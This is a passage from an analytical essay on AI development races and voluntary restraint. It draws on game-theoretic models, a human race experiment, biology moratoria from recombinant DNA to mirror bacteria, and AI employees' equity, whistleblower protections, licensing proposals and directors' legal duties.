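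### What Gan's numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a hypothetical scenario worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgments, not measurements. Gan used the same scenario's figure of 40 percent risk under strict regulation to estimate how much safety research helps.

Gan also did not measure how much a head start is worth to an AI company. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their compute into research, then solved for the strength of contest that would make this their best choice. At that research share, another month of delay would cut hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and the hazard externality can justify refusing a cut of at most 0.75 points, so the contest has to account for the remaining 7.5. The finding that the contest creates most of the pressure at the racing speed therefore follows largely from the assumed research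 share, as Gan acknowledges. With a contest half as strong, the labs would put only 8 percent of their compute into research and run a 49 percent risk.

The calculation does show that if labs believed racing carried a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, cared only about their own payoffs and still put half of their compute into research, then impatience and the hazard externality could not explain their behavior, and something like a contest would have to explain it.

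A simpler explanation is that the labs do not believe the 75 percent figure. In Gan's model, if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, labs would put more than half of their compute into research even without competition. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but a lab whose leaders thought it was about 10 percent would have reason to race even if coming first brought no reward. This supports McGinnis's point about scientists who doubt the forecasts. A common rule would still slow such a lab somewhat, because even at a 10 percent risk, another month of delay cuts hazard by 0.63 points, more than the 0.25 points the labs require as a group.

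The direction of the result depends less on the assumptions than its size does. When Gan varied the assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first closed between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. In the model, requiring more safety work does not replace a limit on speed. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. A common rule on research with the same safety share would lower it to 4.1 percent. For the same reason, audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not stop the race.

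For a company thinking of slowing down, the most important assumption is that each lab fixes its research share for the whole takeoff. This means a lab cannot slow down, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't.

### When rivals can respond

Earlier models had the same limitation. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. They showed how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Each developer chooses only once, so rivals have no chance to reciprocate another's caution.

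*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the race over many rounds. Developers who skip safety precautions move faster and save money, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. When the final prize is large compared with earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is high enough, developers learn to take the precautions. If it is low enough, they skip them and are better off as a group. In between, they skip them even though they would all do better developing safely. If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, this middle range runs from a risk of about 33 to 78 percent.

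Han and colleagues found that reciprocity did not change the outcome, though it helps in many repeated games. They tested it by adding developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. It worked better to add safe developers who slowed down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct, even though this also slowed the safe developers themselves. This could protect everyone in the middle range of risk, but where the risk was low it could hold back worthwhile development.

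The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a more hopeful conclusion about reciprocity, because companies in their model share an interest in avoiding disaster and can watch each other. To see the difference, suppose that in the two-company example the chance of catastrophe when both go fast is 25 percent instead of 35, and a fast company beats a slow one with probability 0.56 instead of 0.9. A company facing a slow rival now expects 47.5 from going slowly and 44.8 from going fast, so it goes slowly. Facing a fast rival, it expects 35.2 from going slowly and 37.5 from going fast, so it goes fast. Each company therefore does best by matching its rival. Both prefer the outcome in which both go slowly, but if both are going fast, neither gains by slowing down alone.

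At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. They are weak evidence of what either man would do, since saying yes to a hypothetical pause doesn't commit them to anything. If they meant it, though, their companies face a coordination problem, since each would stop if it could be sure that the others would.

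In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Developing the technology creates the danger, and a company that stops can keep selling what it has already built. If each company sees at once when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go. At that point, a company would rather stop than continue alone, even though its rival can no longer advance. The rival can therefore stop first, confident that the other will follow.

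The reasoning depends on information and trust. Both companies may race until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be the kind of company that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm, because each company may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, and the danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on the danger itself and on three rates: how fast a company's own progress raises its profit (*α*), how fast a rival's progress lowers it (*β*), and how fast safety advances as a fraction of top development speed (*g*).

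If the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace together, because each would earn more by racing. If the danger is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a permanent race breaks down, because a company would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Between these limits, either racing or a safe pace can last. The gap between the limits is (1 − *g*)*β*, which widens as a rival's progress does more damage to a company's profits, so the trouble again comes from what companies can take from each other rather than from how much they earn in total.

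Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in this middle range. A company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both are safe from that point on. If the rival keeps racing and the first company has to resume, the slowdown was a mistake, but it reduces the company's earnings by only about 1.5 percent, from 0.3448 to 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. The size of that loss depends on the numbers chosen, but the case shows that a company can try a slowdown without ruining itself if it can reverse the decision.

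A safe pace is also easier to keep when companies cannot hide what they have. If a new model stays secret until its release, a company can race for months before anyone notices, and its rival may never catch up. In the middle range, a safe pace may therefore hold only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten it.

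These results weaken the claim that a company can never afford to slow down first, but they don't show that companies will coordinate. The model has only two companies, both know exactly how far safety has advanced, and even then the race remains a possible outcome throughout the middle range. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies care only about lost profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, a safe pace would be easier to maintain.

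### What people did in an experimental race

The models assume that companies calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 340 people who completed the experiment were recruited online, and each played a company competing with one other participant to develop a technology.

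In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe development, each got 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone farthest won 100 units. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often that player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had always chosen it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

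Two players who always chose safe development would average 59 units each over the expected nine rounds. Two who always chose unsafe development would average about 61 at the lowest risk level, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had much to gain from mutual restraint, but they often chose unsafe development.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. Their statistics indicate more unsafe play in that group than in the other two, although one figure caption gives the reverse.

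The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the idea that developers match each other, which could support restraint as well as undermine it, since a safe move was also more likely to follow a safe one. But the researchers found this pattern while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they caution that it doesn't prove one move caused the next.

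Fear of falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, may well drive people to take risks, but the experiment provides weaker evidence for this. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. In the fuller statistical analysis, this difference was clear only when both players had been safe in the previous round, and only in the version that also accounted for a player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead played unsafely more often than those who were behind.

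Other researchers have tested AI systems in similar races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind, and that presenting the same race differently could change how they played. The paper describes these findings as exploratory.

The human experiment also leaves out the possibility of gaining by passing danger on to others, which companies have. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and participants often took it anyway. If an AI company races, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

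## Whether scientists refuse profitable work

Joy's oath would have required scientists to refuse dangerous work whatever the personal consequences, and McGinnis predicted that they would break it for industry money. Biologists have tried something similar at least three times, asking one another to refrain from certain recombinant DNA experiments, from starting pregnancies with edited human embryos, and from building mirror-image bacteria. How well these cases test McGinnis's prediction depends on how much money the scientists stood to make from the work.

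### Recombinant DNA before there were companies

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, urged Berg to stop the experiment because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. Mertz had already told him she would not continue it.

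*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that her decision may have kept her from becoming the first person to clone a gene, which meant getting bacteria to copy a gene from another organism. By June 1972 she had found an easy way to join DNA from any two sources and had made molecules she might have used for cloning. When someone at a conference that August asked whether she had tried, she answered that she had destroyed the molecules in a steam sterilizer. She did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people," as Distillations magazine quotes her.

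Other scientists soon did what she had refused to do. By March 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had used the joining method that Mertz had published with a colleague to combine bacterial genes and copy them in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another student of Berg's, then worked with them to clone a frog gene. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technology, and Mertz got no share of the patent.

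Mertz's refusal affected what the others did as well as who got the credit, so this isn't a clear win for the critics. Morrow had watched her give up her experiment, and he chose frog DNA partly because it was much less likely to raise safety concerns than genes from a tumor virus. Gene cloning went ahead without the tumor virus genes that had worried Pollack most. This was a failure for someone who wanted to stop genetic engineering altogether, as Mertz did at the time, but a partial success by the standard of fine-grained relinquishment.

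Because of the frog experiment, Berg and ten other scientists asked for a wider halt. In a letter to the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they called on scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists to weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that the risks were "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile research might have to be abandoned. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter.

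Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium, despite widespread consternation among scientists. Berg organized the moratorium, so he is not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and decided, over some objections, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976.

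The scientists who paused were competitive. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH when it wrote the guidelines, compared young biologists of the period to investment bankers in their knack for spotting the greatest rewards. The rewards he meant were discoveries, and a laboratory that waited risked losing one to a rival that kept working. The pause therefore counts against the strongest claim about competition, that nobody will hold back while rivals might continue.

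But several things made it easier for the scientists to stop. They were giving up only two types of experiment, and they expected the pause to last months. Most of them depended on public money, so a laboratory that ignored the letter risked offending the people who reviewed its grants. Berg acknowledged that they also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because they wanted the science to move forward and did not want to leave the rules to others. Scientists who wanted to go ahead sometimes appealed to the public good rather than personal gain. At an earlier meeting on tumor viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that the lives saved by cancer research might far outweigh the loss of five or ten people.

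### The patent that Stanford filed during the pause

Some money was at stake. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read a New York Times article about the frog experiment and the prospect of bacteria that could make insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that universities should not leave all the financial benefits of their research to private industry. Cohen submitted the invention to Reimers's office on June 24, a month before the letter in Science appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium.

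The application broke no promise, because the letter covered experiments, not patents, but it embarrassed the scientists who knew about it. Two weeks before the Asilomar meeting, Reimers recorded their worry about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford's lawyer tried to reassure them by saying that neither Cohen nor Boyer would personally profit from the invention. Few people at Asilomar seem to have known about the application. When Robert Helling, a co-author of the first cloning paper, asked Cohen about it there, Cohen refused to discuss it.

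Cohen and Boyer thus did not have to choose between restraint and profit. Any drug made with their technique was years away, so a delay of a few months cost them almost nothing in sales, and the patent application protected Stanford's claim. A company faces a much harder choice when pausing work would delay a product it could sell next month.

Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. This clever idea would make access to a profitable technology depend on safe conduct. But Stanford would have had to turn away paying customers to enforce the requirement, and Reimers conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

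### What changed when companies formed

In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. A few months later the NIH published its guidelines, which sorted experiments by the containment required, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out). The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money. Companies took no federal grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, and Congress never passed a law that did.

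The race to clone the insulin gene came closest to testing what scientists do when safety rules restrict work on a valuable product. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) in work on the rat insulin gene. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and he apparently misunderstood the difference. But Yi reports that UCSF scientists discovered the breach on February 4 and kept working with the bacteria until early March. They later destroyed the bacteria. Their published paper described an experiment with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before they finished, and some people suspected that they had not done the experiment as described.

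An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists racing for insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". David Martin, a microbiologist at UCSF, blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" for souring relations there. The breach supports McGinnis, but it does not show that money alone caused it. Ullrich worked in a university laboratory that had to follow the guidelines, and being first would have brought him scientific fame even if nobody had planned to sell insulin.

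Genentech dealt with the same rules differently. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. He had also seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. The company therefore paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build an artificial insulin gene. The rules were meant to keep unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA out of living bacteria, so they did not cover artificial genes. By September 1978 Genentech had used bacteria to make human insulin and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly.

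The rules made the riskier method slow and expensive, and the company, hoping for profit, switched to a safer one. It used an artificial gene whose makers knew its whole sequence, so the gene did not carry the hidden viruses that the rules were meant to exclude. A good rule should have this effect, though a critic of Joy could call the artificial gene a loophole that the company found as soon as there was money in it. The switch was possible only because a safer method existed.

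Other companies looked for places with weaker rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that prohibited P4 work and made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone. (The National Library of Medicine's history wrongly suggests that no local controls became law.) *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) reports that Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped to found Biogen, feared the city's rules would delay him and did important cloning experiments at a British government laboratory for biological warfare research. In California, Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

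Yet when Biogen chose a site for its American laboratory in 1980, it picked Cambridge and helped the city revive its ordinance, which had been repealed through a clerical mistake. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred strict but settled rules to the uncertainty in neighboring towns, where the same fight might still break out. They accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and resisted only a full permit review every year, which might have shut down a plant after they had spent millions on it. The Genetics Institute came to the same view after trying Somerville, which had no ordinance. Some 200 residents came to question its plans, and the city considered banning the work. The company opened in Boston after a similar dispute and then moved to Cambridge.

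Biogen's choice shows that companies will sometimes welcome a binding rule for commercial reasons. It does not show that they would give up a product, because Cambridge regulated the work but did not ban it. Fears about the technology had also faded by then. According to Berg, hundreds of millions of experiments over the next few decades caused no documented harm to public health.

### Why historians doubt the heroic version

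Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can regulate themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls its reputation "near-mythic" and argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a time but eventually bred distrust. At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organizers considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit from it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed, was absent.

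The scientists at Asilomar therefore set aside the designed plague that Joy feared. They agreed on how to avoid accidents but not to give up any kind of knowledge, and some soon regretted going even that far. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, spent the following years campaigning against any legislation on recombinant DNA.

Berg, who organized the moratorium, came to doubt that anyone could repeat it. In 2004 he wrote that newer disputes in biology were often "beset with economic self-interest" as well as conflicts over religion and values. In a 2008 essay on Asilomar for the journal Nature, he recalled that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could meet and speak freely. By 2008 many worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. Berg thus agreed with much of the profit objection,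 though his concern was who employs scientists rather than their greed. A company scientist who wants to speak up may be constrained by a contract or a manager, and may risk her job, more than a tenured professor would.

### Editing human embryos

By 2015 biologists had a cheap and fairly precise tool, CRISPR–Cas9, for changing the DNA of living cells. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on to later generations. Scientists call this heritable or germline editing, and distinguish it from somatic editing, which changes cells that a patient does not pass on to children.

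Two groups published calls for restraint that spring. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes how 18 people met in Napa, California, and how Baltimore and others then urged scientists to "strongly discourage" attempts at heritable editing in the clinic while they studied its safety. Berg also signed this call, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. Edward Lanphier and colleagues suggested a voluntary international moratorium, according to Drug Discovery News' *Out of order*. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing somatic treatments, and his group worried that a public backlash against edited babies would damage that work too. He therefore had a commercial reason to favor restraint.

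Guttinger argued that the plan copied from Asilomar would not work here. A precautionary ban can end safely only if researchers can study the danger without exposing anyone to it. In the 1970s they could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Experiments on cells and animals can reveal some of the mistakes an editing tool makes, but the full effects of a change to human DNA appear only as a person grows up. The research that might justify lifting the ban would therefore include the act the ban forbids.

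In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had gone ahead with only a small team, despite other scientists' objections since 2015. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court found that he and two colleagues had acted for fame and profit. He had founded a gene-sequencing company, but the experiment brought in no money. His wish to be first seems at least as good an explanation as profit, so the temptation in the critics' argument does not have to be financial.

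After the announcement, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues, again including Berg, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019). They asked governments to forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, rather than rely on scientists alone. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body for companies that develop cell and gene therapies, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Most of the alliance's members sold nothing that the moratorium would forbid, and like Lanphier they had a reputation to protect.

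It did not deter new companies that had no such business to lose. Later in 2025 the startup Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease, and Manhattan Genomics announced a similar aim. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company would not go ahead unless research showed the method to be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked at places abroad where the law might allow it to work. The critics' reasoning holds up well here, because most of the industry held back and left the opportunity to whoever had not agreed to do so.

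The main obstacle for these companies is the law. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would edit embryos for pregnancy, which blocks lawful trials in the United States. Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed policies around the world and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though a few allowed exceptions. China has since made it a crime. These laws make it hard to sell the product openly, but they do not stop a company from raising money or doing laboratory research.

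### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed components, and natural DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, December 2024) that such a bacterium might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, because those defenses work by recognizing molecules of the usual shape. The predators that normally eat bacteria might not be able to eat it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

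Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They asked that nobody try, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. They did not trust safety features meant to keep the bacterium from surviving outside the laboratory. Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell herself and gave up that work. Scientists discussed the issue further at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

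The warning about mirror bacteria is the best example of the kind of relinquishment Joy wanted. The danger was a self-replicating organism, the scientists acted long before anyone could build it, and some of them gave up a goal they had been pursuing. But they gave up very little money. Commercial interest is mostly in individual mirror molecules, which cannot copy themselves and may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The warning did not cover this work. A mirror bacterium might one day have made such molecules cheaply, but chemists can make small ones without it.

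The harder decision is whether to take an intermediate step and build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A company might want one to make large mirror proteins cheaply. A mirror ribosome on a laboratory bench is not alive and cannot spread, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Scientists have disagreed about whether to restrict this step. If mirror drugs become valuable, giving up the ribosome will mean forgoing more profit than giving up the bacterium has, and scientists' restraint has not yet been tested in this way.

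### Comparing the three cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable embryo editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake when restraint began | Large but years away, with a patent application under way | Small, with a larger market in somatic treatments | Very small, with some interest in mirror drugs |
| Groups able to do the work | Several, mostly in publicly funded laboratories | Many, since the tool is cheap | None yet |
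| Legal backing | None during the pause, then conditions on grants and some local laws | Bans in many countries, but no enforceable worldwide ban | No specific law when the warning appeared |
| What happened | The pause held for about seven months, and work then resumed under guidelines | At least one scientist broke ranks in 2018, and companies have since raised money | Some scientists stopped, and nobody is known to have built one |

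Three cases are too few to separate the effects of money, law and the number of developers, especially since the cases differ in many other ways. The worst failure occurred where the most people could do the work, rather than where the most money was at stake, which fits the earlier point about the number of developers. Recombinant DNA had by far the largest commercial future, yet its pause held because the profits were distant and the people who hoped to earn them could wait.

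Scientists have shown that they will give up prestige, time and even a cherished project. But none of these moratoria required a large group of them to give up a fortune they could have made, which is the kind of sacrifice McGinnis's prediction was about. The insulin race is a closer case, and some scientists in it kept going after they knew they had broken a rule.

### What refusal costs an AI company's staff

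Employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do face that kind of sacrifice. These companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar rights that vest, meaning employees come to own them in installments. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year because she thinks the work is dangerous, she gives up $3 million. If the shares have tripled in value by then, she gives up $9 million. Refusing costs her more as the company does better, which may be when its technology is becoming more dangerous.

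Exit terms can put even vested shares at risk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, left without signing. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to the New York Times. After the Vox report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise.

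Kokotajlo is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody turns down this much money. His case also shows why few people would, since he had to be ready to lose most of his family's wealth just to keep the right to speak. Because he kept the equity in the end, his case doesn't prove that people would generally keep an oath despite such a penalty. A company also learns very little about its other employees' opinions when most of those who leave have promised to keep quiet.

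Resigning also may not stop the work. A company can usually replace one engineer, and the replacement may worry less. Gene cloning, for example, went on without Mertz. Some people who resign over safety carry on with similar work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, a rival that also trains frontier models. That may have been a sensible way to do safety research, but he did not relinquish the technology in Joy's sense.

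Speaking out may accomplish more than leaving, because it gives outsiders information they could not otherwise get. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism of the company over risks, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

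California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. This protection applies even if the company has broken no law. Catastrophic risks under the act include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

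The protection is limited. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices something alarming may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but does not create a general right to tell a newspaper. The law therefore helps with the part of Joy's oath about reporting violations, but it does not protect employees who refuse the work, and one who resigns on principle still loses her unvested shares.

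### Letters that ask for a rule

Bloomberg reported that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked government to act but did not pledge to stop any work themselves. In Berg's 1974 letter, by contrast, the signers promised to defer their own experiments and asked other scientists to do the same.

Some of the AI employees may have wanted to keep both a clear conscience and their shares, but their request also makes sense if they believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Someone who would gladly work more slowly under a common rule may reasonably refuse to give up $3 million if a colleague would do the work instead. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry would accept limits on it, but not of how many would obey a limit that nobody enforced.

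Employees have more power when they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The company could not have replaced them all. But the employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned sale of their shares at a high price was in doubt while he was gone. A threat to leave unless the company slowed down would put the value of those shares at risk.

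Employees could make such a threat less risky by making it conditional. Each could promise to stop a certain kind of work only if, say, 70 percent of the people able to do it at every leading company made the same promise. Nobody would lose anything by signing unless enough others signed too. This would help people who hold back only because they fear acting alone, but it wouldn't sway those who simply want the money. A company could also try to hire people who hadn't made the promise, so the plan would work best if the necessary skills were rare.

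### A license instead of an oath

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed a stronger remedy in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a license. To get one, engineers would complete standard training and show they were competent. They would have to follow technical and ethical standards written by their profession, and a professional tribunal could investigate complaints from colleagues or the public. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to work in the field.

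Sharma's main example is a group of AI tools that companies and researchers rushed to build during the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. Later reviews found basic errors in how their makers had trained and tested them, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although some hospitals were already using them. Under Sharma's proposal, selling such a tool would be malpractice. She expects that engineers who could lose their livelihoods would hesitate, and would be bolder about refusing when a company told them to build more and faster.

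A license makes it harder than an oath does for an employer to get around an engineer's refusal. Suppose a company offers an engineer a $500,000 bonus to skip a safety test. If she has sworn an oath, she can refuse, but the company can offer the bonus to someone who has sworn nothing or cares less. If her license requires the test, anyone who replaces her must also be licensed and would risk their own career by skipping it. The company then has no one to ask unless it finds an engineer who doesn't expect to be caught. She can also explain her refusal without accusing her manager of anything, by saying that she would lose her license.

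An oath depends on scientists who will give up profitable work on principle. A license also gives less principled scientists a reason to refuse such work, because they could lose the right to practice. Licensing is a common rule applied to workers rather than companies, and it could reduce both temptation and competition, since every company under the same law would have to hire from the same pool. The NIH guidelines influenced university biologists in a similar way, because a scientist who ignored them could lose the grants her laboratory depended on. Company scientists did not face that threat, since their employers took no NIH money, but the threat of losing a license would apply to them too.

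The proposal works best when experts already agree on what counts as bad practice. They largely agree about testing a medical tool, but not about whether a more capable general model would be too dangerous to build. Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. She may be right in the long run, but until standards exist, a tribunal could hardly take away someone's license for breaking them.

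Her wording leaves another gap, since the license would cover only people who build commercial products. An AI system might do serious harm during testing, before there was any product to sell, and a government laboratory might never sell anything. Companies could also move the work to a country without licensing, as Gilbert took his cloning experiments to Britain. The people who wrote the standards would earn their living from AI. Doctors and lawyers have often used licensing to keep out competitors, a risk Sharma acknowledges and proposes ways to counter. For Joy's purposes, the greater danger is that engineers whose shares would lose value if work stopped might write standards that never required anyone to stop.

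## Investors, ownership and promises to stop

Even if every AI engineer needed a license, executives and directors would still decide whether their company trained its next model. American law gives directors a good deal of freedom to give up profit for the sake of safety, although many people assume it requires a company to earn as much as it can for its shareholders. Most of the pressure on directors to keep going comes from how AI companies finance their work.

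### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, follows the business judgment rule. Judges there will not second-guess a decision directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Suppose a board delays an AI model for a year of testing and loses $5 billion in sales. A shareholder who sued would probably lose, because the directors could answer that a disaster would have cost more in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and they would not have to prove it.

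People who think the law requires companies to put profit first usually cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, a 1919 case in which the Michigan Supreme Court told Henry Ford that a business exists mainly for its stockholders' profit. The court ordered a large dividend, but it refused to block the factory expansion that the shareholders also opposed, saying that judges are not business experts. In 2014 the US Supreme Court said in Burwell v. Hobby Lobby that corporate law does not require businesses to put profit above everything else.

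The freedom has limits. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had openly said they were not trying to make the company more valuable to its shareholders. Joy's relinquishment is therefore legally harder for an ordinary company than a delay, because a board that shut a profitable AI business forever for purely humanitarian reasons would be on weaker ground than one that paused it.

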